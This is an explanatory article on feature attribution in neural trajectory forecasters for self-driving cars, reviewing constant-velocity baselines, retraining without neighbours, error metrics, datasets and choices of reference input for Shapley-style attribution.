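# Do driving forecasters use other road users or only a vehicle's own past motion? Feature attribution in trajectory prediction

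## What a driving forecaster is given, and what it means to rely on an input

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, means estimating where a road user will be over the next few seconds from the recent positions of that road user and others nearby. A self-driving car needs these estimates for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it before it can choose its own path. Researchers mostly produce them with a forecaster, a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

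A driving forecaster might have to predict the motion of a car approaching a junction at 10 metres per second. An oncoming car is waiting to turn across the first car's lane, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and a self-driving car some way behind is recording the scene with cameras and laser scanners. The approaching car is the target agent, and its recorded positions and speeds are its own history. The waiting car and the pedestrian are neighbours, meaning other road users whose tracks the forecaster also receives. The self-driving car, which carries the sensors, is the ego vehicle, and here it is also a neighbour. A map usually supplies the lanes and crossings, and sometimes the state of the traffic lights.

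Suppose the forecaster predicts that the approaching car will slow down. That prediction may have come from the waiting car's track, or from the last half second of the approaching car's own history if its driver had already lifted off the accelerator. The predicted path and its score can be identical in both cases. Feature attribution is meant to distinguish them by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output or to its accuracy.

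The difference matters most when the target's own past motion gives few clues about what it will do next. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two such recorded scenes. In one, a vehicle waits for a pedestrian to clear the crosswalk before it turns. In the other, a vehicle pulls onto a street only after an oncoming vehicle has turned off. A few seconds of standing still provide very little information about when a car will start moving.

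The word "ego" causes some confusion because studies differ in whose future they predict. Many predict the motion of the other cars, but *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) predicts the motion of the self-driving car itself, because its human labellers needed camera and laser data, which exist only from that car's point of view. The ego vehicle is therefore also the target agent there, and "neighbours" means all other road users.

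### The task and the parts of a forecaster

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, write the task as learning a conditional distribution:

$$P\left(X^{i}_{t+1:t+\Delta t} \mid X^{1:n}_{t-h:t}\right)$$

Here $X^i$ is the state of target agent $i$ (position, perhaps velocity and acceleration), $t$ is the present, $h$ is the length of the history and $\Delta t$ is how far ahead the model predicts. The superscript $1:n$ on the right covers all $n$ agents in the scene, including the target. A forecaster that relied only on the target's own history would in effect have learned $P(X^{i}_{t+1:t+\Delta t} \mid X^{i}_{t-h:t})$, whatever other inputs it received.

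The formula describes marginal prediction, which forecasts one target at a time. In joint prediction, the model outputs futures for several agents together, so that two cars do not both take the same gap. Waymo, the self-driving company, runs public challenges of both kinds. According to *MotionLM* (2023), a marginal entry has six paths with likelihoods for each target, and a joint entry has six weighted pairs of paths for two interacting agents.

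Most forecasters have three parts. A history encoder turns each agent's track into a list of numbers. An interaction encoder then combines the target's list with those of its neighbours. A decoder turns the result into future positions, usually as several alternative paths, because the same past can lead to more than one future.

An early and influential example is the pedestrian model in *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). Its history encoder is a recurrent network that processes each person's track one time step at a time, with the same weights for everyone. To represent interactions, the model combines each other person's encoding with their position relative to the target, passes the result through a small network, and keeps the largest value in each component across people. This step, called pooling, produces a summary of fixed length however many people are in the scene.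 The decoder starts from the target's own encoding, the pooled summary and random noise, so sampling new noise produces another path.

Other designs treat the scene as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an entry $A^{ij}$ equals 1 if agent $j$ counts as a neighbour of target $i$. The network computes an edge encoding $E^{ij}$ for each such pair and then, in the simple version that Makansi and colleagues give, averages them:

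$$\bar{E}^i = \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} E^{ij}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the target's neighbours, the agents whose entry in $A$ is 1.

An auditor can therefore remove a neighbour by setting one entry of $A$ to zero, without changing the rest of the network. Attention, the third common design, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and computes the weights from the agents' encodings.

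In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) advise against using those attention weights to measure reliance, citing earlier work in which such weights often failed to match other measures of a feature's importance. The forecasters they audit, several of them transformers, still follow the same three-part plan, which the paper calls "Encoder-Interactor-Decoder".

An interaction encoder lets a model use neighbours, but training may not teach it to do so. The training objective rewards accuracy whichever inputs it comes from, and the target's own past is an easy input to use. Makansi and colleagues point out that this past is informative most of the time, while interactions are sparse and brief, though sometimes crucial. Ettinger and colleagues similarly note that vehicles in raw driving data mostly go straight at constant speed.

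### Scoring a forecast

The basic error is a distance in metres between where the target went and where the model put it. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all predicted time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. When a model outputs $K$ paths, the usual scores take the best of them:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert y_t - \hat{y}^{k}_t \right\rVert$$

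with $y_t$ the true position and $\hat{y}^k_t$ the position on path $k$. The final-step version is minFDE.

Suppose the approaching car at the junction brakes for the car turning across its path, and a forecaster predicts two possible paths for the approaching car. The numbers are invented, and distances are measured along the lane from the approaching car's current position.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | ADE | FDE |
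|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 8 m | 13 m | 15 m | | |
| "Carries on", probability 0.9 | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 8.0 m | 15 m |
| "Brakes", probability 0.1 | 8 m | 12 m | 14 m | 0.67 m | 1 m |

The minADE over two paths is 0.67 m, which is excellent, but the forecaster assigned 90% probability to a path that runs straight through the junction and ends 15 metres from the true endpoint. A planner that acted on the more likely path would have used a badly wrong forecast.

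Miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the $K$ paths ends close enough to the truth, has the same weakness. With a threshold of 2 m, the example counts as a hit. For its *Motion Prediction* challenge, Waymo sets separate thresholds along and across the direction of travel and halves both for very slow agents.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does register the misplaced confidence. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true path, so lower is better. Spread each path's position at three seconds into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The density at the true 15 m is then about 0.024, and the NLL is 3.7. Swap the two probabilities and the NLL falls to 1.5, while minADE, minFDE and the miss rate do not move at all. (Densities can exceed 1, which is why published tables contain negative NLLs.)

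Best-of-K scoring makes a model look more accurate. In *Social GAN*, Gupta and colleagues scored the same trained network twice on pedestrian data. Its average error was 0.74 m with a single sampled path and 0.67 m with the best of 20. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same effect on Waymo's data, where minADE kept improving as they allowed more paths. Mean average precision, which penalises confident wrong paths, levelled off at three to six paths. Waymo now ranks its motion challenge by a variant of mean average precision.

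An audit that measures only minADE may also understate a forecaster's use of neighbours. A forecaster with no access to neighbours can output one path that carries on and one that yields in every scene, and one of the two will usually be close to the true path. The waiting car's track could mainly help the forecaster assign better probabilities to the two paths, but minADE does not measure those probabilities. Makansi and colleagues call the minimum-based scores biased, and use NLL for every model in their audit that outputs probabilities.

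### The datasets that recur

ETH-UCY combines two collections of pedestrian recordings, with 1,536 people in all. Gupta and colleagues use the common protocol of observing 3.2 seconds and predicting up to 4.8 seconds. The Stanford Drone Dataset is overhead video of pedestrians, cyclists and some vehicles on a university campus. The usual horizon is again 4.8 seconds, predicted from about two seconds of history. Papers such as *MultiPath* (2019) give errors on this dataset in video pixels, so they can't be compared with errors in metres.

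Two datasets were recorded from cars. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The nuScenes forecasting task, summarised in *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022), is to predict a vehicle's next six seconds from at most two seconds of history. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds from six American cities. Its forecasters receive one second of history and predict the next eight seconds for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. *RetroMotion* (2025), which uses the Waymo data, lists the inputs as position, velocity, acceleration and bounding boxes, plus road markings and traffic lights.

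Ettinger and colleagues built the Waymo dataset by searching a much larger collection of recorded driving for merges, unprotected turns, close passes and similar encounters. They say that nuScenes was not collected with complex interaction in mind. This affects what an audit can find, because a model cannot learn from encounters that hardly occur in its training data. Errors on the two datasets are also not directly comparable. Jost and colleagues note that nuScenes scores use a six-second horizon, whereas Waymo scores are averaged over several horizons, for example three, five and eight seconds.

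SportVU contains tracks of the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games. Horizons vary between studies; *Learning Group Interactions and Semantic Intentions for Multi-Object Trajectory Prediction* (2024) follows earlier work in observing two seconds and predicting four. Makansi and colleagues added the dataset because they expected players to react to one another strongly and often, which also makes it useful as a positive control for an audit. If a method finds that a model makes no use of neighbours on a basketball court, the fault may lie with the method or the model, but is unlikely to lie with the data.

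### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do neighbours matter?" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

To test whether neighbours carry useful information in the data, researchers train one model with neighbours and another without, and compare their errors on unseen scenes. The idea goes back to the economist Clive Granger, who proposed in 1969 that one time series influences another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what everything else provides. Ettinger and colleagues made such a comparison with a simple recurrent forecaster that already had the map and the traffic lights. Adding an encoder for interactions between agents cut the eight-second minADE from 1.52 to 1.34 m for vehicles, but only from 0.65 to 0.63 m for pedestrians. On the scenes selected for interaction, with two agents scored jointly, the vehicle error fell from 2.92 to 2.42 m.

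So neighbours do carry information about vehicles in Waymo's data, though part of the gain may come from the extra network capacity. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the neighbours could be uninformative or this model could have failed to extract the information.

Ettinger and colleagues also measured influence more directly, by checking how much the forecast for one agent shifts when the model is given another agent's true future. The shift, a divergence between the two forecast distributions, exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive scenes and 48% in the standard ones. This is evidence that the agents' movements are linked, but it doesn't show that the link is visible in the past second, which is all a forecaster has when it predicts.

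Retraining a model without neighbours cannot show whether the original model uses them, because the new model may have learned to compensate. At the junction, it might learn to use the slight early braking in the target's own history and score as well as a model that used the waiting car. Post hoc removal instead tests the original model, by deleting an input and seeing what changes. Makansi and colleagues do this with many combinations of inputs and average the results into Shapley values, which give each input a share of the accuracy. However, the auditor must choose a substitute for the missing input, and an unnatural one can distort the predictions for reasons unrelated to the neighbour. Makansi and colleagues caution that a value near zero does not prove that the neighbour has no influence in the real traffic. If an influence is known to exist, a near-zero value suggests that the model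 has failed to capture it.

The result of an audit also depends on whether the auditor measures changes in the output or in its accuracy. If deleting a neighbour makes one forecast 0.5 m better and another 0.5 m worse, the average error stays the same. An audit of mean accuracy would show no reliance, although both forecasts changed. Roelofs and colleagues found that deletions often improved forecasts, so they average the absolute size of the change in each scene.

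*Does the model use the neighbours that influence the target?* Neither test above can answer this, because a forecaster may rely on parked cars or distant traffic that only correlated with certain manoeuvres in the training data. The auditor needs a standard from outside the model. Roelofs and colleagues had people label the causal agents, the road users that influenced the self-driving car's driving. Deleting all the others should not change the forecast. Makansi and colleagues use a cruder standard that needs no labels. They insert a dummy neighbour, an agent copied from another scene or time, which should contribute nothing to the forecast.

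A model can use an input and still fail this test. Jost and colleagues report that current forecasters do use neighbours, but that which neighbours help varies widely between copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. If two copies disagree about whether the car waiting to turn matters, at most one of them can be right.

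## Testing how far own history goes without neighbours

Two simple comparisons should come before any attribution. The first compares the forecaster with a constant-velocity model, which has no learned parameters and does not use neighbours. The second compares it with the same network retrained without neighbours. Both estimate how accurate a forecast can be from the target's own past alone, and therefore how much of the forecaster's accuracy could come from neighbours.

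A constant-velocity model assumes that the target keeps the velocity it had between the last two observations. In the junction example, the path labelled "carries on" was such a forecast, placing a car travelling at 10 metres per second 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. If a forecaster with a full interaction encoder cannot beat this baseline on a benchmark, its score there is no evidence that it uses neighbours, or anything else beyond the latest step. If it clearly beats the baseline, it may have extrapolated the target's braking, followed a lane on the map or responded to another car, and comparing the two error figures does not distinguish between these explanations.

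Retraining without neighbours does isolate one input, though it tests a new model and not the one already trained.

### Constant velocity against neural networks

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, made both comparisons on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings. With $p_i^t$ for the position of pedestrian $i$ at time step $t$, their constant-velocity model is

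$$\Delta_i = p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}, \qquad \hat{p}_i^{\,t+k} = p_i^t + k\,\Delta_i \quad (k = 1, \dots, 12)$$

Each step lasts 0.4 seconds. A person who covered 0.5 m in the last step should be 6 m further along after twelve more if they keep the same speed and direction. The neural networks received eight observed positions and predicted the next twelve. ETH-UCY has five scenes, and each network trained on four of them before predicting the fifth.

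The table gives the average displacement error in metres. RED is a recurrent network that receives only the target's track, while SR-LSTM also passes messages between pedestrians. Social GAN is scored on the best of 20 sampled paths, so Schöller and colleagues also sampled 20 paths from the constant-velocity model, rotating its direction by random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

| Scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM | Constant velocity, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 |
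|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The baseline has the lowest average error in both settings, but most of its lead over RED comes from the Hotel scene. Its lead is 0.20 m there and a total of 0.03 m across the other four scenes. With sampling, Social GAN does better than the baseline in three of the five scenes, but its average error is higher because of ETH-Uni and Hotel.

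Some of these wins also don't show whether neighbours help, because RED has no neighbour input and the pre-trained Social GAN in the comparison was its best-performing version, which does not model interactions. Of the networks that did receive neighbours, SR-LSTM averaged 0.45 m, and SoPhie, a generative model that also uses images of the scene, averaged 0.54 m with sampling. Both figures come from the models' original papers, so the test conditions may not match exactly. To find out why the networks did no better, Schöller and colleagues ran three further analyses on RED and on a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers.

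### What the networks learned from the target's own track

The Hotel result came from a shortcut that failed. A network that receives absolute coordinates can learn where and in which direction people usually walk, even without a map. Schöller and colleagues call this an environmental prior. It was wrong at Hotel because most people there walk vertically across the image, whereas in the other four scenes most walk horizontally.

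On Hotel, the feed-forward network had an error of 1.59 m. Replacing absolute positions with step-to-step displacements reduced the error to 0.45 m, and rotating the training tracks by random angles brought it to 0.30 m, close to the 0.27 m of the constant-velocity baseline. RED's error was also 1.59 m without these corrections and 0.30 m with them. Averaged over the five scenes, the corrected RED had an error of 0.41 m, against 0.39 m for constant velocity, so the networks roughly tie with the baseline once they no longer depend on the layout of the training scenes.

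A change in preprocessing therefore moved the error on one scene by more than a metre, while neighbours affect the error on this dataset by only centimetres. It is therefore easy to credit neighbours with a difference that has another cause. Schöller and colleagues suspect that this had already happened in *Social Attention* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2018), which attributed the poor scores of a simple recurrent network to its lack of neighbour information. Vemula, Muelling and Oh had trained that network on absolute positions without any rotation.

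The second analysis measured how much each time step of the target's history influenced the prediction. For each test pedestrian, the researchers added up the absolute values of all predicted displacements to get a single number $f$. They then computed the gradient $\nabla_t f$, which is how fast $f$ changes when step $t$ of the history $\mathcal{H}_i$ changes slightly. The share of step $t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \nabla_t f(\mathcal{H}_i) \rVert}{\sum_{t'} \sum_i \lVert \nabla_{t'} f(\mathcal{H}_i) \rVert}$$

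In a constant-velocity model, the latest displacement would receive 100% of the attribution. In the feed-forward network, it received 68.2%, the displacement before it received 8.1%, and the remaining five received between 3.8% and 6% each. In RED, the latest displacement received 80.3% and the one before it 8.3%.

A gradient share measures sensitivity, not accuracy. It also reflects a small change in one step while all the others stay fixed, which hardly ever happens in real walking. The displacements within a track correlate at 0.91 to 1.0, so a low share may mean that a step is useless or that the network got the same information from another step.

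Retraining tests more directly how history affects accuracy. Schöller and colleagues shortened the history one step at a time, down to a single displacement, and retrained both networks from scratch at each length. The feed-forward network's error was 0.42 m with the full history and 0.41 m with one displacement, while RED's went from 0.41 m to 0.40 m. Errors at the lengths in between differed by a few millimetres, with no trend. On this dataset, motion before the latest step did not improve either network's average forecast.

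### Adding neighbours, and even their futures

The third analysis trained three versions of each network. The first received no information about neighbours, the second received the last eight positions of the 12 nearest people, and the third received those people's next 12 true positions, which would not be available in real forecasting. If interactions matter and a network can learn them, these future positions should improve its predictions.

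| Average displacement error | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.42 m | 0.47 m | 0.44 m |
| RED | 0.41 m | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |

Adding information about neighbours made both networks' predictions worse. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict from past motion, and that in most cases they probably have little influence on where people walk. They note that Gupta and colleagues had also seen no benefit from adding neighbours to Social GAN.

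The result supports a weaker conclusion than that, because a network can in principle ignore a useless input by giving it a weight of zero, and would then score the same as the version without neighbours. An increase in error means that training failed to find this solution and fitted accidental patterns. The setup made this easy, since twelve neighbours with eight positions each add 192 numbers to an input that otherwise holds 14, and the recordings contain fewer than 2,000 pedestrians. The input also listed neighbours in order of distance, so two people who swapped ranks between scenes swapped places in the input.

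One of the paper's examples points to the same weakness. A feed-forward network predicted a path straight through a group of standing people, even though its input included their true future trajectories. The network had the information it needed to avoid the collision, so the failure lies with the network and its training.

Averaging could also conceal a real effect. Suppose that one pedestrian in twenty is making way for somebody, and that good use of neighbours would cut the error in those cases from 0.8 to 0.5 m. The overall average would improve by 0.015 m, much less than the 0.04 to 0.05 m that the extra inputs added to these networks' error. The experiment also lacked a positive control, such as the basketball data that Makansi and colleagues later used. It still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that a low average error on ETH-UCY is no evidence that a forecaster uses neighbours,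 because a model with no neighbour inputs achieves it too.

### Cars at constant velocity

Schöller and colleagues left open whether their findings apply to vehicles, whose interactions may be much more predictable because vehicles move in highly structured surroundings. A constant-velocity model does worse on cars, but how much worse depends heavily on how the makers of each dataset chose which cars to predict.

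*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) reports that assuming a car keeps its speed and heading gives an average error of 4.61 m over six seconds on nuScenes. The most likely paths from two learned forecasters, MTP and MultiPath, had errors of 4.42 and 4.43 m, about 4% lower. The paper's own model, which attends to neighbours and the map together, reached 3.77 m. Progress on the single-path score has been slow since. The lowest error in a comparison table in *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction* (2026) is 3.51 m, for the graph-based forecaster LaPred++.

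A tougher physical baseline is the "physics oracle" from *CoverNet* (2019). It makes four forecasts by holding either speed or acceleration constant and either heading or turning rate constant, and keeps the one closest to the true path. On nuScenes it scores 3.69 m, slightly better than the 3.77 m above. But picking that forecast requires knowing the true path, so the fairer comparison is with the best of several learned paths, and Messaoud and colleagues report 1.85 m for the best of five. Their model covers the possible futures far better than simple physics does, but it is much less good at predicting which of them will happen.

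In *Argoverse* (2019), forecasters observe two seconds and predict three, and the paper reports an error of 3.53 m for constant velocity. This baseline uses the average velocity over the full two seconds, which increases its error when a car is speeding up or braking. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), forecasters observe five seconds and predict six. The prediction length is the same as in nuScenes, yet the constant-velocity error is 7.75 m. The paper attributes this to its selection procedure, which kept tracks that scored highly for unusual motion, complicated road layouts and the presence of other road users.

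Waymo's figure is higher still, at 11.0 m for vehicles at eight seconds. There too, Ettinger and colleagues favoured targets that do not travel straight or at constant velocity. A large constant-velocity error on these benchmarks thus shows that the chosen cars changed speed or direction, but not that other road users caused the change or that a forecaster needs their tracks to predict it.

Even after such selection, the average mostly reflects simple driving. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) classifies 18,518 of the 24,984 Argoverse 2 test scenarios (74%) as straight.

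Distance errors also don't show when forecasts made without neighbours collide with other road users. Ettinger and colleagues measured how often a vehicle's predicted path overlapped the recorded position of another road user. This happened for 38.4% of vehicles when the forecast assumed constant velocity and for 27.9% with a learned model that had no neighbour input. In the scenes selected for interaction, the rates rose to 44.2% and 36.3%.

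### Retraining vehicle forecasters without neighbours

Several papers report errors for vehicle forecasters trained both with and without neighbours. The Waymo rows below come from Ettinger and colleagues, except the one labelled SparScene.

| Data and setting | Score | Without neighbours | With neighbours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo vehicles, no map | minADE, 8 s | 2.63 m | 1.67 m | −37% |
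| Waymo vehicles, map | minADE, 8 s | 1.54 m | 1.36 m | −12% |
| Waymo interacting vehicles, no map | joint minADE, 8 s | 4.16 m | 2.89 m | −31% |
| Waymo interacting vehicles, map | joint minADE, 8 s | 2.94 m | 2.45 m | −17% |
| Waymo, SparScene, map | minFDE, 8 s | 3.28 m | 2.73 m | −17% |
| nuScenes, frozen language model, no map | ADE, 6 s | 3.73 m | 3.18 m | −15% |
| First Argoverse dataset, no map | ADE, 3 s | 2.15 m | 2.15 m | 0% |

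Neighbours improve forecasts much less when the model also has a map. On Waymo, they cut the error by 0.96 m without a map and by 0.18 m with one. About four-fifths of their apparent value therefore duplicates information in the map, probably because moving cars trace the lanes they drive in. For example, a car that has just turned left ahead of the target shows that the road allows a left turn, even if the two drivers don't affect each other. The rows with a map better show whether forecasters use neighbours as road users rather than as evidence of the road layout, and the gain in those rows is 12% to 17%.

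*Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes encoded tracks through a large language model whose weights stay fixed, and trains only the parts around it. It predicts the motion of the ego vehicle, as do driving planners that use only the car's own past. Adding neighbours to the input lowered the average six-second error from 3.73 to 3.18 m, and then adding the map lowered it to 2.92 m. Because neighbours were added before the map, part of the 0.55 m improvement may come from information about road layout that the map would also have supplied. The errors also vary widely, with standard deviations of 4.98 m without neighbours and 4.46 m with them, so a few very bad forecasts could account for much of the difference.

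*SparScene* (2025) trained its model on a fifth of Waymo's data and added inputs in stages. With only the target's history and the lanes, the error at eight seconds was 3.28 m. Adding the motion of surrounding traffic to the lanes reduced it to 2.89 m, and adding direct links between agents on connected lanes reduced it to 2.73 m. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing how traffic was moving in each lane, and less from relating one vehicle to another. Each addition also enlarged the network, so a stricter control would train the full network on neighbours shuffled between scenes.

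The last row shows zero partly because the "social" input in *Argoverse* consisted of only three numbers: the distance to the nearest object in front, the distance to the nearest one behind and the number of neighbours. A car waiting to turn across the target's lane would barely affect them. The prediction also extended only three seconds ahead, and according to *Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) most vehicles in that dataset go straight.

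An input can be relevant even if adding it makes a network's predictions worse. In *Argoverse 2*, a recurrent network with only the target's track had an average single-path error of 3.05 m, and adding map information raised it to 5.07 m, although roads clearly affect how cars move. *Argoverse 2* interprets this as a sign that its baselines made poor use of the map. A similar explanation may also apply to the pedestrian networks that got worse when they received neighbours. A graph-based model in *Argoverse 2* with both map and neighbours had an average error of 3.09 m, no better than the recurrent network with the target's track alone, although its error at the final step was lower (7.71 against 8.28 m).

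Some experiments remove part of a model's treatment of neighbours but still let it use information about them. *SWIFT* (2026) reports that removing its "interaction reasoning" module raised the final error on nuScenes from 6.73 to 7.37 m, an increase of 9.5%. The reduced model still related agents to one another in pairs, so the increase measures the benefit of a more elaborate treatment of neighbours over a simpler one. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would predict without any information about neighbours.

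For pedestrians, results on Waymo's much larger dataset mostly agree with the ETH-UCY result. Without a map, adding neighbours barely changed the average distance error, from 0.73 to 0.74 m, so the small size of ETH-UCY cannot be the whole reason neighbours did not help there. But the miss rate in the same Waymo comparison fell from 22% to 18%. In the interactive scenes, the pedestrian results were mixed. Adding neighbours lowered the joint error from 2.45 to 2.22 m when the model had no map, but raised it from 2.69 to 2.73 m when it had the map and traffic lights.

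### How much history a vehicle forecaster needs

Benchmarks differ widely in how much past motion they supply and how often they sample it. nuScenes gives two positions per second, compared with ten in Argoverse 2, according to *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026). *STEP* (2025) points out that forecasters that need little history are useful in practice, because a self-driving car may have to react to somebody it has only just detected.

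*TaPD* (2026) measured how a shorter history affects forecasting error on both Argoverse datasets. On Argoverse 2, a forecaster trained and tested on the full five seconds had a minADE over six paths of 0.658 m, while one trained separately on only the last second had 0.675 m, less than 3% worse. On the first Argoverse dataset, training on half a second instead of two seconds raised the error from 0.606 to 0.669 m, or 10%. Vehicles thus differ somewhat from the pedestrians of ETH-UCY, for whom a single displacement was enough, but the last second still provides nearly all the useful history. Some history is still necessary, since *HiMAP* (2026) found that a forecaster given only the current state and a map performed poorly.

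*TaPD* also tested the forecaster trained on five seconds of history with only the last second as input, without retraining it. Its error rose from 0.658 to 0.861 m, an increase about twelve times as large as with retraining. The first four seconds add very little information that a retrained model cannot get from the last second, but the original model had come to depend on them. Removing the earlier seconds post hoc revealed this dependence, which retraining alone would have missed.

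## Removing an input and measuring its share of the accuracy

Cutting five seconds of history down to one is a mild form of removal, because the forecaster still receives a real track. Removing a neighbour or the target's whole history leaves a gap that the auditor has to fill. The auditor must decide what the attribution should explain, how to take an agent out of the scene, and what to put in place of the target's own history. Each decision affects the attribution scores, and the choice of replacement history can make the same neighbour look negligible or important.

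### Explaining the path or its error

Feature attribution divides a single number among a model's inputs. Makansi and colleagues list the model's prediction, its uncertainty and its performance as candidates for that number. They chose performance, measured as forecast error.

Explaining the prediction does not require knowing the true future, so a car could do it while driving. *Probabilistic Prediction of Longitudinal Trajectory Considering Driving Heterogeneity with Interpretability* (2023) takes this approach, estimating how strongly each input, including measures of driving style, influenced a forecast and in which direction. But a forecast consists of many coordinates, often for several alternative paths, so the auditor must first reduce it to one number, such as the distance travelled or the shift from the original forecast.

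An error-based attribution needs a recording of what happened next, but it shows which inputs improve the forecast and which make it worse. Even within a single scene, it can miss the model's reaction to another road user. If deleting the waiting car at the junction moves the predicted endpoint from 1 m short of the true position to 1 m beyond it, the error stays the same and the method attributes none of the accuracy to the waiting car.

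The values also have the same unit as the error metric. Shares of minADE are in metres, unlike shares of NLL, so an auditor can't compare the size of a neighbour's contribution between a model scored by minADE and one scored by NLL.

### Taking a neighbour out of the scene

Ideally, the forecast after removing a neighbour would be the same as if that neighbour had never been there. In graph-based forecasters, Makansi and colleagues approximate this by cutting the neighbour's edge to the target. But in a plain average over four neighbours, one cut raises the weight of each remaining edge encoding from one quarter to one third, so part of the change in the forecast may come from the neighbours that remain. If the network passes information between agents several times, the removed neighbour can also still affect the target through a third agent, unless the auditor cuts the neighbour's other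 edges too.

If there is no graph to edit, the auditor can mask the neighbour's track, either by flagging it as missing or by overwriting its values. The flag is safer if the model was trained with it. Overwriting the track with zeros is risky because zero is a valid measurement. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* that a velocity of zero means the vehicle has stopped. In coordinates centred on the target, a position of zero puts the neighbour on top of the target.

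The third option is to swap the neighbour for a random agent from another scene and average over many such swaps. Researchers disagree about how to draw the replacement. Lundberg and Lee, who adapted Shapley values to machine learning in 2017, proposed drawing it from cases that fit the inputs still present. If the target is braking, the replacement would then usually be another car that gives it a reason to brake. This keeps the scene realistic, but it makes the replacement depend partly on the target's history. A neighbour that the network ignores could even receive credit, because its presence changes which replacements the auditor draws for the inputs that the network does use. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that the replacement should be drawn without regard to the other inputs, because removing an input is an intervention. Their version is better for finding out what a trained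 model relies on, although it produces less realistic scenes.

On the basketball data, Makansi and colleagues compared cutting edges with randomly swapping in players from other games. The results differed only slightly and led to the same conclusions. The researchers preferred cutting edges because it needs far fewer model runs.

Even a clean deletion can change the output for a trivial reason. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, deleted objects one at a time from the input of PlanT 2.0, a network that plans the ego vehicle's path in simulation. PlanT's output depends slightly on the order of the objects, so they first measured how much reordering alone changed the plan. They then counted a deletion as meaningful only if it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These thresholds exceed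 99% of the changes caused by reordering. They are also quite high, since a car whose only effect was to lower the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second would count as irrelevant.

### A stand-in for the target's own history

A forecaster can run without any one neighbour, but it can hardly run without the target's past track, which also sets where the forecast starts. To measure what the past track contributes, the auditor therefore has to replace it with a reference input.

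Makansi and colleagues use a motionless track as the reference, so the value of the history includes all the accuracy gained from information about the target's motion, including the fact that it moves at all. A constant-velocity track would keep the latest speed and direction and remove only earlier changes, such as braking or the start of a turn. This would make the reference error, and therefore the credit given to the history, much lower. A track from a randomly chosen agent gives the model a specific but wrong speed, which can push the error above that of the motionless track.

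The meaning of a row of zeros depends on the input format. If the model receives displacements, zeros describe a motionless target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* that zeros describe steady motion in a straight line if the model receives relative speeds. They compared zeros, the mean and random values as replacements for the encoded history, but did so in a method for training pedestrian forecasters rather than in an audit. Their method subtracts the forecast made with the replacement from the forecast made with the real history. On ETH-UCY, the average error was 0.40 m with zeros, 0.44 m with the mean and 0.42 m with random values, compared with 0.47 m for the unmodified model. The choice of replacement made little difference to accuracy there, but the random version also used zeros at test time, and similar accuracy after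 training doesn't imply similar attributions.

Lu and colleagues want the reference to represent missing information, so they look for one on which the model performs as badly as possible. They add random noise to positions, speeds and headings, and check that the forecast is worse than with a reference of zeros. This criterion is questionable for comparing a vehicle's own history with its neighbours. A worse forecast at the reference leaves more improvement to divide among the inputs, and most of the extra credit may go to the input that corrects the distortion the auditor introduced.

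### Scenes unlike any in the training data

When an auditor removes an input, the error may rise because the altered scene is unusual rather than because the network has lost information. Suppose a car brakes hard behind a stopped van. Deleting the van leaves the car braking on an empty road. Replacing the car's history with a motionless track leaves it standing still in a lane of moving traffic. Replacing the van with a random vehicle may put that vehicle on a pavement or make it overlap with another car. The training data contain few scenes like these, if any, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

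Deleting a neighbour is usually the mildest of these changes, since the number of agents already varies between training scenes. Replacing the target's history is more drastic. The same doubt applies to the *TaPD* test that shortened the history without retraining. The error may have increased partly because the network relied on the earlier seconds and partly because it had never received a track of that length.

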